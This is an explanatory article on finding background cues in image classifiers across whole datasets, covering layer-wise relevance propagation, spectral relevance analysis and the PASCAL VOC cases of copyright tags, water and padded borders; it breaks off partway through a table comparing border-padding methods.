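# Explaining image classifiers across a whole dataset: finding reliance on background cues and grouping similar predictions

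## How explanations of single images are computed and grouped

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "horse" or "boat" to a photograph. Developers train a model, today usually a neural network, on thousands or millions of labelled photographs by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of photographs not used in training. High accuracy on this set is the usual evidence that the model has learned the task.

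High test accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on an irrelevant cue, because developers mostly collect the photographs first and split them afterwards, so a regularity that runs through the collection ends up in both the training and test sets. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse photographs in the benchmark PASCAL VOC 2007 carry a copyright tag. The tag predicts the label within that dataset but is not part of what "horse" means. Such a link is called a spurious correlation. A model that relies on the tag will classify the tagged photographs correctly in both training and testing. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that accuracy therefore stays high through model selection and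 testing, and can then drop sharply in a new setting where the cue is missing.

The tag is an example of a background cue, a feature outside the labelled object that a model uses as evidence for the label. Other examples are water, sky and the border of the picture. Researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour when a model gives right answers by relying on a spurious correlation. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, but was found in 1907 to be reading its examiner's body language.

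Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, contrast such naturally occurring cues with backdoors, triggers that an attacker plants in the training data. A backdoor overrides the valid evidence in a picture, whereas a natural cue nearly always appears next to valid evidence (the tagged photographs do show horses), so it influences the output less and is harder to notice.

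### Scoring the pixels of one image

Finding such a cue requires knowing which parts of an image produced the output. An attribution is a score for how much each input part (a pixel, a word, an internal channel of the network) contributed to one prediction. The scores for one image can be drawn as a heatmap, also called a relevance map, often with red for pixels that count towards the label and blue for pixels that count against it.

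The work on grouping heatmaps grew out of one attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, adds them up and passes the sum on, in many image networks only if the sum is positive. At the top stands one number per class. Call it $f(x)$ for the class of interest, where $x$ is the image. LRP starts from that number and goes through the layers in the opposite direction, dividing the number among the neurons below until it reaches the pixels. The total stays constant on the way down, so the pixel scores $R_p$ add up to the output:

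$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because whatever flows into a neuron from above flows out to the neurons below.

Each neuron's share of the work determines its share of the score. Write $a_i$ for the value of neuron $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ for the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the layer above, and $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ for what $i$ contributed to $j$. Neuron $i$ gets the same fraction of $j$'s score $R_j$ as it supplied of $j$'s input, and it collects such portions from all the neurons above it:

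$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

A neuron therefore scores high if it contributes much to neurons that themselves score high.

A network with two pixels, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let pixel 1 lie on the horse, with the value 1, and pixel 2 on the copyright tag, with the value 2. Hidden neuron A has weights 1 and 1.5 for the two pixels, hidden neuron B has weights 1 and 0.5, and the output has weight 2 for A and 1 for B. Going up:

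- A = 1 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4
- B = 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2
- f(x) = 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10

In the backward pass, A gets a score of 8 and B gets 2, because those are the amounts they contributed to the output of 10. Pixel 1 contributed a quarter of A's input and half of B's, so it gets 8 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. Pixel 2 contributed the rest, so it gets 8 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 7. The pixel scores also add up to 10, and seven tenths of the evidence for "horse" came from the tag.

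Most neurons in real networks also have a bias, a constant added to their input. The bias absorbs part of the score, so the sum over the pixels matches $f(x)$ only approximately. Positive and negative contributions can also nearly cancel, which makes the denominator tiny and the scores huge. One variant of the formula, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. Another, LRP-γ, gives positive contributions extra weight. Where a layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, Lapuschkin and colleagues assign the whole score to that value. At the input layer, they add up the scores of each pixel's red, green and blue components.

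The choice of LRP variant affects how readable the heatmaps are. When Samek and colleagues explained a network that estimates age from faces, using LRP-ε in every layer gave heatmaps that switched constantly between positive and negative from place to place. Using different variants for different layers gave heatmaps that a person could read. New kinds of layer have also tended to need their own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by running LRP on the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records for computing gradients.

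Gradient-based methods instead measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In the small network, the gradients are nearly equal, 3 for the horse pixel and 3.5 for the tag pixel, even though the tag pixel contributed more than twice as much to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues object to plain gradients for this reason, because they describe how the function varies locally rather than the prediction itself. Integrated gradients refines the approach by averaging the gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, then multiplying each pixel's average by the change in its value between the two images. If the output for the reference image is zero, these scores again sum to $f(x)$.

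Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls, so it needs no access to the network's internals. Setting the tag pixel to zero takes the small network's output from 10 to 3. This drop of 7 agrees with LRP because a network this simple behaves like a linear formula. In deep networks, the methods give different results. Samek and colleagues found that occlusion marks coarse regions, while integrated gradients produces a dense speckle of positive and negative pixels. They found that LRP keeps fine detail but tends to mark whole features.

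Speed also matters when explaining a whole dataset. On VGG-16, a widely used image network, the same team computed 2.4 explanations per second with occlusion, 5.8 with integrated gradients and 204.1 with LRP, which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. At those rates, a million images would take almost five days with occlusion and under an hour and a half with LRP. None of the three methods is guaranteed to produce scores that are faithful to the network, because nobody has the true explanation for a real model to compare them with.

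### Why single heatmaps and averages fall short

A heatmap with a bright spot on the tag is strong evidence about that one photograph, but it doesn't show how the model handles the rest. A heatmap with all its score on the horse doesn't prove that the model is sound either, because, as Delzer and Bender point out, many inputs do not contain the cue at all. If a cue drives 5% of the predictions for a class, a person who reads twenty randomly chosen heatmaps has a 36% chance of missing it. Reading every heatmap is hardly practical, since a million of them at ten seconds each would take one person almost four months without a break. Anders and colleagues add that finding cues by reading heatmaps depends on the reader's keen perception and knowledge of the field.

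Methods that describe a model as a whole have a different weakness. Some of them measure how strongly the output responds to a concept, such as stripes, but an investigator has to pick the concept beforehand, so these methods can only test a suspicion someone already has. For this reason, Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where several developers of the grouping method work, presents the method as a bridge between these two approaches in its short description, *Spectral Relevance Analysis*.

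Averaging all the heatmaps of a class loses information that the individual heatmaps contain. In the example of ships that Lapuschkin and colleagues give, the average shows a bright area in the middle of the picture, while the individual heatmaps show that the score lies on the wheelhouse for some ships and on the sails or the bow for others.

Averaging heatmaps also hides the difference between weak but consistent reliance on a cue and strong but rare reliance. Suppose two models classify the same hundred images, all with a tag in the corner. In the first model, the tag receives a tenth of the score in every image. In the second, it receives the whole score in ten images and none in the other ninety. The average heatmap has the same value at the corner for both models, a tenth of the score. But removing the tag would leave the second model with no evidence for ten of its images, while the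 first would keep nine tenths of its evidence in every image. An average can still give a hint of a cue that is common and always in the same place, as the horse tags are.

Because LRP scores add up, an analyst can also sum them over chosen parts of the input and chosen groups of images. Samek and colleagues call this relevance pooling. For a set of pixels $\mathcal{I}$ and a group of images $\mathcal{G}$ the pooled score is

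$$R_{\mathcal{I},\mathcal{G}} = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_{i,n}$$

where $R_{i,n}$ is the score of pixel $i$ in image $n$. This would separate the two models above at once, provided that the analyst already knew which ten images to put into the group. Usually that is the very thing to find out.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by their heatmaps. A prediction strategy is a pattern of evidence that a model uses for many images of one class. If a model has such a strategy, the heatmaps of those images should be similar, and a clustering algorithm should be able to pick them out. SpRAy uses spectral clustering, a general-purpose technique, with settings taken from von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007).

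The analysis handles one class at a time and starts by computing a heatmap for every image with that label. VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so each heatmap has 50,176 scores, and small shifts alone will make two heatmaps of the same strategy differ in many of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore shrank each heatmap by laying a 20 × 20 grid over it and adding up the scores in each cell. This leaves 400 numbers per image and puts photographs of all shapes in the same format. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells led to the same qualitative results, so the exact resolution seems to matter little.

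The shrunken heatmaps then become the points of a graph. Each heatmap is linked to its k nearest neighbours, the k heatmaps whose 400 numbers differ least from its own. Two heatmaps are linked even if only one has the other among its nearest k. The team set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for a class of a thousand. A table $W$ records the links, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.

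In an example with six heatmaps, the scores concentrate on the animal in three and on a corner of the picture in the other three. With k = 2 (the logarithm of 6 is 1.8), each heatmap links to the two others of its own kind, so the graph consists of two separate triangles.

In a drawing of six points the triangles are obvious. In a table with a thousand rows they are not, and the graph Laplacian is a device for counting them. Let $D$ be a table with the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is

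$$L = D - W$$

and for one of the triangles it reads

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its use lies in an identity. Give every heatmap $i$ some number $v_i$. Then

$$v^\top L v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences across all links. The sum is zero only if heatmaps with a link between them always have the same number. In a graph that hangs together, this forces one number on every point. In a graph of two separate pieces, each piece can have a number of its own, so there are two independent solutions. These solutions are the eigenvectors of $L$ with eigenvalue 0. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that multiplication by $L$ merely stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches.) The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of separate pieces. The two triangles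 have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, with two zeros for two groups.

Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose one of the animal heatmaps also has some score in the corner, so that its two nearest neighbours are now one animal heatmap and one corner heatmap. The animal heatmap dropped from that pair still has it among its own nearest two, so no link disappears, and one new link joins the triangles. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The graph is now connected, so only one eigenvalue is zero, but the second is still far below the third. A jump like this between successive eigenvalues is called an eigengap, and the number of small eigenvalues before it is an estimate of the number of clusters, here still two.

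The eigengap is more reliable when the groups are more distinct. Following a demonstration in the tutorial, Lapuschkin and colleagues drew random points around four centres, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a line. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero and a clear gap followed them. At 0.4, the eigenvalues were no longer all zero, but the gap still indicated four groups. At 0.8, the groups overlapped too much to leave a clear gap. A class with a single strategy should have a large jump right after the first eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues instead rise in even steps, the class may have several strategies that overlap, and the eigenvalues alone are not enough to determine how many.

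In their experiments the team used a normalised version of the Laplacian,

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$$

which corrects for differences in the number of links and makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes of different sizes. For the joined triangles it yields 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. The numbers are different and the largest gap is in the same place. Comparing classes by their smallest eigenvalues tells an analyst where to look first, and for datasets with very many classes Anders and colleagues condensed the comparison into a separability score.

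Too large a k can merge separate groups. With k = 3 in the example, every heatmap would need a neighbour from the other group, so the two triangles would be joined. A strategy the classifier uses on k images or fewer cannot form a separate piece of the graph, because each of its heatmaps must link to at least one heatmap outside the group. In a class of a thousand images with k = 7, a strategy therefore needs at least eight images to form a separate piece. Von Luxburg recommends the nearest-neighbour graph as a first choice, but warns that the results can be quite sensitive to the choice of graph and its parameters, and that the usual rules of thumb lack a firm theoretical basis.

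Once the number of clusters is fixed, the eigenvectors provide the numbers used to assign heatmaps to clusters. In the joined example, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.44 has the values 1, 1 and 0.56 for the animal heatmaps and −0.56, −1 and −1 for the corner heatmaps. The sign separates the two kinds, and the values closer to zero belong to the two heatmaps that the link joins. With m clusters, each heatmap gets m numbers, one from each of the first m eigenvectors. A simple algorithm such as k-means, which groups points around m centres, then uses these numbers to assign the cluster labels.

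One could run k-means directly on the 400 grid values, without building a graph. Delzer and Bender note that the original paper doesn't explain why it uses the graph. They guess the reason is that spectral clustering can also handle irregularly shaped groups, which k-means alone handles badly.

An optional last step uses t-SNE, a technique for drawing data with many dimensions, to place the heatmaps on a flat map that people can inspect. Near neighbours stay close together on the map. An analyst can colour it by cluster and open a few examples from each. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the map from the table of links. Anders and colleagues later used the eigenvector values instead, so that the groups of points on the map match the clusters more closely.

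The same steps could be run on the photographs themselves, but they would group them by scenery and colour, because two photographs with the same small tag differ in nearly everything else. If the tag fills 4 of the 400 cells, the distance between the photographs depends mostly on the other 396. In the heatmaps of a model that relies on the tag, those 396 cells hold almost none of the score and the 4 tag cells hold nearly all of it, so the two heatmaps are nearly identical. If a model ignores the tag, the tag leaves no trace in its heatmaps, even when it appears in every photograph. Clusters of heatmaps therefore describe the model, not just the data as clusters of photographs do.

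Comparing heatmaps cell by cell groups images by where a cue appears as much as by what it is. The same tag can produce two clusters if it falls in different cells in portrait and landscape photographs, and a cue whose position varies from image to image may produce no cluster. Overlapping cues, such as a colour cast and a background texture, are also hard to tell apart in a pixel heatmap. For these, Delzer and Bender suggest clustering the attribution scores of a deeper layer of the network, where separate channels tend to respond to separate concepts.

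The clustering produces a handful of clusters, each showing that a group of predictions shares a pattern of evidence. Whether that pattern is a fault depends, according to Anders and colleagues, on what one expects of the model and on knowledge of the subject, so a person has to decide. For example, in the heatmaps of a network that estimates age from faces, Samek and colleagues found baldness as evidence for both the youngest group (up to two years) and the oldest (sixty and over), and a broad smile as evidence against the oldest. Both patterns look equally definite in a heatmap, so a person has to know that babies are often bald and that old people smile to accept the first and reject the second.

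## Horse photographs with copyright tags, and boats recognised by water

The tagged horse photographs became the best-known example in this field because two models with almost the same score on "horse" recognised horses in very different ways. The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, which contains 9,963 images with labels for twenty kinds of object. Researchers used it as a benchmark for years without noticing the copyright tags. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, came across them while reading heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues later ran SpRAy on the same two models, so for the horse class the analysis tests whether clustering can recover an already known cue.

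### Two models with nearly the same score

One of the two is a Fisher vector classifier, a type of model common before deep networks replaced it. It describes a photograph by statistics of small patches. For each patch, the software records the directions of the edges as 128 numbers and compresses these to 80. It has already fitted 256 typical kinds of patch to the training photographs. The Fisher vector of a new photograph lists, for each kind, how many patches resemble it and how their 80 numbers deviate from that kind's average and spread. This makes 1 + 80 + 80 = 161 numbers per kind and 41,216 in total.

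The software does this eight times: once for the whole photograph, once for each of three strips and once for each quarter. This scheme, called a spatial pyramid, produces a list of about 330,000 numbers. Each of the twenty classes has its own linear classifier, which multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the products.

The other model is a deep network that had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. The team then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 115,300 crops from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

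Both models were tested on the 2007 edition, which uses average precision. To compute it for "horse", one ranks all test photographs by the model's horse score and, at each photograph that shows a horse, calculates the share of photographs up to that point that show horses. Average precision is roughly the mean of these shares, so a model that ranks every horse photograph above all others gets 100%. The Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45% on "horse" and the network 81.60%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Over all twenty classes, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99% and the network 72.12%.

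LRP has to be adapted for a Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues apply the usual proportional rule from the output down to the patches, then spread each patch's score evenly over its pixels, which makes the heatmaps much coarser than those of the network. To check that the heatmaps were still informative, they replaced image regions with noise, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The output fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

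### Four ways to recognise a horse

On the photograph that Lapuschkin and colleagues use as their main example, the network's heatmap lights up on the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector heatmap of the same photograph has nearly all its score in the lower left corner, where the copyright tag is. SpRAy, applied to the Fisher vector heatmaps of all the horse photographs in the test set, found four strategies:

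- a horse with a rider
- a tag in a portrait-format photograph
- a tag in a landscape-format photograph
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

Two of the four are the same cue, the copyright tag, in different places. The hurdles are a cue because many of the photographs were taken at tournaments. Unlike the tag, hurdles have some connection with horses, but a photograph can show a hurdle without a horse.

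The eigenvalues of the Fisher vector heatmaps have clear gaps after the third and the fourth, which suggests several well-separated clusters. "Horse" has the lowest second eigenvalue of the twenty classes for the Fisher vector classifier, so an analyst who ranked the classes by that value would have examined it first. When the same analysis is run on the photographs themselves or on the network's heatmaps, the largest gap comes right after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one connected group. t-SNE arranges the photographs by composition and colour, while the Fisher vector heatmaps form two separate groups of tagged photographs beside the main group.

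Clusters and heatmaps only describe the model, so the team also changed the pictures. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The bright area in the corner of its heatmap disappeared, while the rest stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the network's output. They then placed a sports car on a green meadow. The horse classifier correctly rejected this picture, but classified it as a horse once they added the tag.

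These edits show, for a few pictures, that adding or removing the tag can change a classifier's answer. Splitting the horse photographs into those with and without the tag gives evidence about the whole class. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference to the network. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes a larger version of the pasting test, which adds a logo like the one on many garbage-truck pictures to 400 test photographs of trucks and compares accuracy with and without it.

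Interventions of this kind matter because a tag highlighted in a heatmap is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on it than it looks. *Feature salience* (2026) compares models trained on photographs of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. When half of each carry it, the watermark doesn't help predict the label. The study still concludes that explanations follow how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. In the horse case, the heatmaps and the edits agree.

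### Boats as an interruption of the water

For "boat", the Fisher vector classifier reached 70.88% and the network 77.20%. The network's heatmaps follow the outline of the boat. In the Fisher vector heatmaps, the positive score lies on the water in the lower part of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues report this pattern for almost all the boat photographs.

The boat itself often counts against the label "boat". Boats that lie entirely below the horizon get negative scores because they cover water. People who block the view of the water also get negative scores, even though almost a third of boat photographs are also labelled "person". An unbroken horizon counts in favour of the label, and in one harbour scene the masts that cross the horizon do too. The network, by contrast, often gives people on a boat a positive score.

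The team also tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network. In the Fisher vector classifier, the image produced strong evidence against "boat" and was labelled "aeroplane". Bach and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to perform much worse on boats out of the water. This example makes that plausible, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate the size of the drop.

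In the Fisher vector model's ranking by second eigenvalue, "boat" comes second after "horse", with a noticeable gap before "car". Its clusters are less clear than those for horses, with one or two subgroups weakly connected to the main group. This is to be expected if nearly every boat prediction uses water. Clustering separates the strategies a model uses for different parts of a class, so a cue that supports the whole class will sit in the main cluster, and an analyst who inspects only the outliers will miss it.

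### Measuring how much evidence lies outside the object

Both papers therefore also use a number that doesn't depend on clusters. PASCAL VOC comes with bounding boxes, rectangles that people have drawn tightly around each object. The outside-to-inside relevance ratio compares the average score of the pixels outside the boxes with the average score inside them:

$$\mu = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{out}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \bar{R}_A = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{p \in A} R_p$$

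Here $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$, and $n_A$ is the number of pixels in the area $A$, either outside or inside the boxes. Lapuschkin and colleagues count only pixels with a positive score and average the ratio over all photographs of a class. A high value means the model gets much of its evidence from the background.

Take a picture of 100 pixels with a boat whose box covers 25 of them. Inside the box, 5 pixels score 0.4 each and the other 20 score −0.05. Outside, 40 water pixels score 0.3 each and the remaining 35 score zero. The positive pixels average 0.3 outside and 0.4 inside, so

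$$\mu = \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 0.75$$

The ratio compares contributions per pixel, not total contributions, so it can understate a background that is large and moderately important. Here the water contributes 40 × 0.3 = 12 to the output and the positive boat pixels only 5 × 0.4 = 2, yet the ratio is below 1, which could suggest that the boat matters more.

The earlier version by Bach and colleagues averages over all pixels, including those with zero or negative scores. In the example, the average is 12/75 = 0.16 outside the box and (2 − 1)/25 = 0.04 inside, so μ = 4. Values from the two papers are therefore not comparable. The earlier version takes into account parts of the boat that count against the label, but it becomes unstable when positive and negative scores inside the box nearly cancel.

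With either version, the Fisher vector classifier generally used more context than the network. Bach and colleagues found its highest values for "boat" and "aeroplane", where water and sky correlate with the label. Values were also high for "chair", "dining table", "potted plant" and "sofa", which all appear in living rooms. They were low for "bicycle", "car" and "motorbike", which all appear in streets, so a street doesn't help a classifier distinguish between them. The value for "sheep" was low because the classifier relied on the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box.

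The network's ratio was lowest for classes such as "aeroplane", "bird", "sheep" and "dog", and unusually high for "chair", "dining table" and "sofa". These last three labels occur together so often that a model can use a table as evidence for a chair and rarely be wrong.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted μ against average precision and conjectured that better performance goes with more reliance on the object. "Boat" and "aeroplane" are exceptions for the Fisher vector classifier, which does fairly well on both by using the background. They drew the trend line with and without these two classes.

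The ratio can miss a classifier's reliance on background. The box around a slim object at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off, contains a good deal of sky, and evidence from that sky counts as evidence from the object. Averaging over a class also dilutes a cue that only some of its images contain. For example, "horse" is not among the classes that Bach and colleagues single out for high context use, although the tag dominates a fifth of its photographs. The ratio also requires someone to draw the boxes, which SpRAy doesn't need.

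### Why the Fisher vector classifier leans on context

Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons. The spatial pyramid provides separate numbers for each part of the picture, so the linear classifier can put a large weight on, say, edges of a certain kind in the lower left quarter. Developers use the pyramid because this rough information about location usually improves performance, but it also makes it easy for the classifier to exploit a tag that is nearly always in the same corner, or water that is nearly always at the bottom.

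The other reason is the training data. The 2007 edition of PASCAL is small and not very diverse, some classes have few examples, and many labels occur together. The network was trained first on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse). So it already had filters that respond to horse-like shapes, and training on PASCAL mostly regrouped them under new labels.

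This account is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two models differ in their features, input resolution and training data. The network was also fine-tuned on the 2012 edition, whereas the one-fifth figure refers to the horses in the 2007 edition. The network didn't rely on the tag, but that isn't good evidence that deep networks in general wouldn't rely on one.

### What a comparison of scores would have missed

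One could hope to find such problems without heatmaps, by comparing which images or classes two systems get right. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this with a method from a study that had compared the performance of deep networks with that of humans and rhesus macaques. Each system gets a signature, a list of its scores by class, and a large difference between two signatures suggests that the systems work differently. The team treated the better model, the network, as the standard. Average precision for six of the classes, in percent, shows what happened:

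| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.32 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 9.00 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.89 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |

The signatures point to birds, dogs and sheep, but give little reason to look at horses, boats or aeroplanes, the classes that SpRAy had picked out. A cue that works on the test set raises the weaker model's score and so hides the difference between the two models.

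In the same study, the team also related performance to properties of the images, and repeated this analysis for "horse". They grouped the photographs by brightness, object size and pose (estimated from the shape of the bounding box), and by the two features that the SpRAy results had suggested, the tag and the hurdle. For each group they computed recall, the share of the horses that a model detects. Both models had higher recall for horses of a reasonable size and for those with upright bounding boxes.

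The tag had the expected effect. Both models also had higher recall on photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector heatmaps highlight the hurdle. The network's heatmaps place the score on the horse and the rider's knees, and none on the hurdle. Hurdles tend to be present when the horse is in a pose that the network recognises easily. Photographers at tournaments tend to catch the horse from the front in mid-jump, which makes the bounding box tall and narrow, and the network found every horse in the group with the tallest boxes.

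The team concludes that this kind of analysis can help verify a feature that someone already suspects but may not be enough to discover one, and that it can attribute one feature's effect to another. That seems right, but they settled the question of the hurdle by looking at heatmaps. Cutting the hurdles out of the photographs, as they had done with the tag, would have been a more independent check.

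### Later looks at the same cue

In *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) published three programs that make the whole procedure easier to repeat. Zennit computes the attributions. It assigns an LRP rule to each layer of a PyTorch network and hooks into the gradient computation, so that a call for the gradient returns LRP scores instead. CoRelAy chains the later steps, such as eigenvectors, clusterings and t-SNE maps, and stores intermediate results so that the user can change one step without recomputing the earlier ones. ViRelAy shows the results in a web browser, where a user can select a group of points on the map and see the corresponding photographs overlaid with their heatmaps.

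As a demonstration, the team returned to the Fisher vector classifier. The map for "bird" was one even cloud, while the map for "horse" had several small outlying clusters. In one cluster, every photograph had a copyright notice at the bottom, and the heatmaps put nearly all the positive score on the notice and negative scores on parts of some horses. The other outlying clusters showed the same reliance on a copyright notice, with a different notice in each. The 2019 analysis had described its two tag clusters by photograph format, so how finely the cue divides into clusters seems to depend on the settings and on how closely one looks.

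The finding was known in advance, and the analysis relied heavily on human inspection. According to ViRelAy's *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a walkthrough of the same project, the k-means cluster labels revealed little here, and someone found the tags by noticing small islands on the t-SNE map. An even map may indicate a coherent strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the class well. The walkthrough describes the even cloud for "bird" as a sign of a robust and coherent strategy, yet the classifier's average precision on birds is only 45.90%.

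Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, replaced the clusters with a filter. It keeps an image if it passes three tests:

- The model is confident in its prediction.
- The heatmap is poorly localised. In the examples they show, its highest point lies outside the object's box.
- The heatmap is faithful. To measure this, they start from a blurred copy of the image, restore the pixels in order of their score and record how quickly the model's confidence returns.

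They applied the filter to a ResNet50 network on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC and on COCO, another collection of everyday scenes. Their examples don't include the copyright tag, but the horse is now a cue, since the model recognised "person" from a horse or a motorbike. In COCO it recognised a tennis racket from the court and skis from the poles. They also found the expected errors, such as a motorbike with nobody on it that the model labelled "person".

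The filter is simple and works image by image, so it can catch a cue too rare to form a cluster. But it needs bounding boxes, and the reader still has to work out what the selected images have in common. Li and colleagues also warn that poor localisation may come from the explanation method rather than the model. The faithfulness test is meant to exclude such cases, but it is also unreliable because half-restored images are unlike any in the training data.

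Neural networks can rely on the copyright tag too. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks whose weights are probability distributions, so one can draw many versions of a network and explain each one. On two horse photographs from the 2007 edition, the tag scored high even in the 5th percentile of the explanations, meaning that about 95% of the versions gave it at least that score. The rider also scored high with high certainty.

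Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) got a similar result without LRP in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*. Their network detects anomalies by learning what normal images look like and giving a high score to anything else. It outputs a coarse heatmap whose sum is the anomaly score, so no separate explanation method can introduce an error. They used ImageNet photographs as the normal images and the PASCAL horses as the anomalies, and expected the horses to score high on the heatmap. In some pictures, the watermark in the lower left corner scored high and the rest of the picture scored low. In others, the high scores were on bars, grids and fences, much like the hurdles that SpRAy had found the Fisher vector classifier relying on.

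## Aeroplanes recognised by the padded border of the picture

The deep network that ignored the copyright tag relied on a different artefact, the padded border of the picture, to recognise aeroplanes. Its average precision for this class was 88.08%, and its heatmaps generally put the score on the body of the plane. In 2015, Bach and colleagues concluded that deep networks decide by the object and ignore its surroundings, even where the surroundings would help. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that people had inspected heatmaps for all twenty PASCAL classes without noticing anything wrong. The team found the problem only when it ran SpRAy.

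### An unusual spectrum and a small cluster

The team compared the five smallest eigenvalues of every class. For most classes, the only large gap came right after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. But the network's heatmaps for "aeroplane" produced large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. The class ranked only third by second eigenvalue, so these gaps were the better reason to examine it more closely.

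The aeroplane photographs can be grouped by scenery without a model. About half show planes in flight against a clear blue sky, and the others show planes on the ground, on runways or in front of airport buildings. In one small cluster of the network's heatmaps, the score lay along the top and bottom borders of the picture. The photographs in this cluster showed blue sky, so it could be mistaken for the same grouping by scenery. A bright strip at the edge is harder to dismiss as noise when it appears in a whole group of heatmaps than when it appears in only one.

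### Where the border came from

The network accepts only square pictures of 227 × 227 pixels, and most photographs are wider than they are tall. The developers first scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side. They then padded it to a square by repeating its outermost pixels, which is common practice, and cut out a piece of the required size. For training, they cut five pieces from each picture, one at each corner and one in the centre, and added a mirrored copy of each.

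Padding can make up 15% of what the network receives. A 4:3 photograph shrinks to 256 × 192 pixels, which leaves 64 rows to pad. If these are split equally between the top and bottom, the central piece contains 192 rows of photograph and 35 rows of padding. The corner pieces also contain 35 rows of padding, 32 on one side and 3 on the other.

Repeating a row of pixels produces a smooth blue band if the row shows sky, and vertical streaks if it crosses grass, buildings or people. Aeroplane photographs mostly have sky at their edges, so a smooth band is a good predictor of the aeroplane label.

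Unlike the copyright tag, this band is not in any of the dataset's original photographs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues call the tag a dataset artefact and the padding a training artefact. Checking every original photograph would not have revealed the problem, and neither would the test score, because the developers padded the test photographs in the same way.

Resizing can also fail to remove an existing cue. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) examines public collections of mammograms in which the format of the image files is linked to the label. In one, KAU-BCMD, resizing all images to a standard size removed the difference in dimensions but left a difference in texture, which still separated the classes at about 0.86 on one copy of the data and 0.85 on another, where 0.5 would be chance. In CBIS-DDSM, no single dimension separated the classes, but size and shape together were associated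 with the label. Padding these images to a square would carry some of this information into the picture, because the width of the padded band depends on the shape of the original.

### Six ways to make a picture square

If the network treats a smooth border as evidence for "aeroplane", a different border should change its score. Lapuschkin and colleagues prepared the aeroplane photographs in the test set in six ways and compared the network's average aeroplane score with the score for the copied border:

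| Method | What is at the edge | Average aeroplane score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied border | The outermost pixels, repeated | Baseline |
| Sky blue | One shade of blue, taken from a test photograph | Falls less than with cropping |
| Crop | The edge of the largest central square, with nothing added | Falls more than with sky blue |
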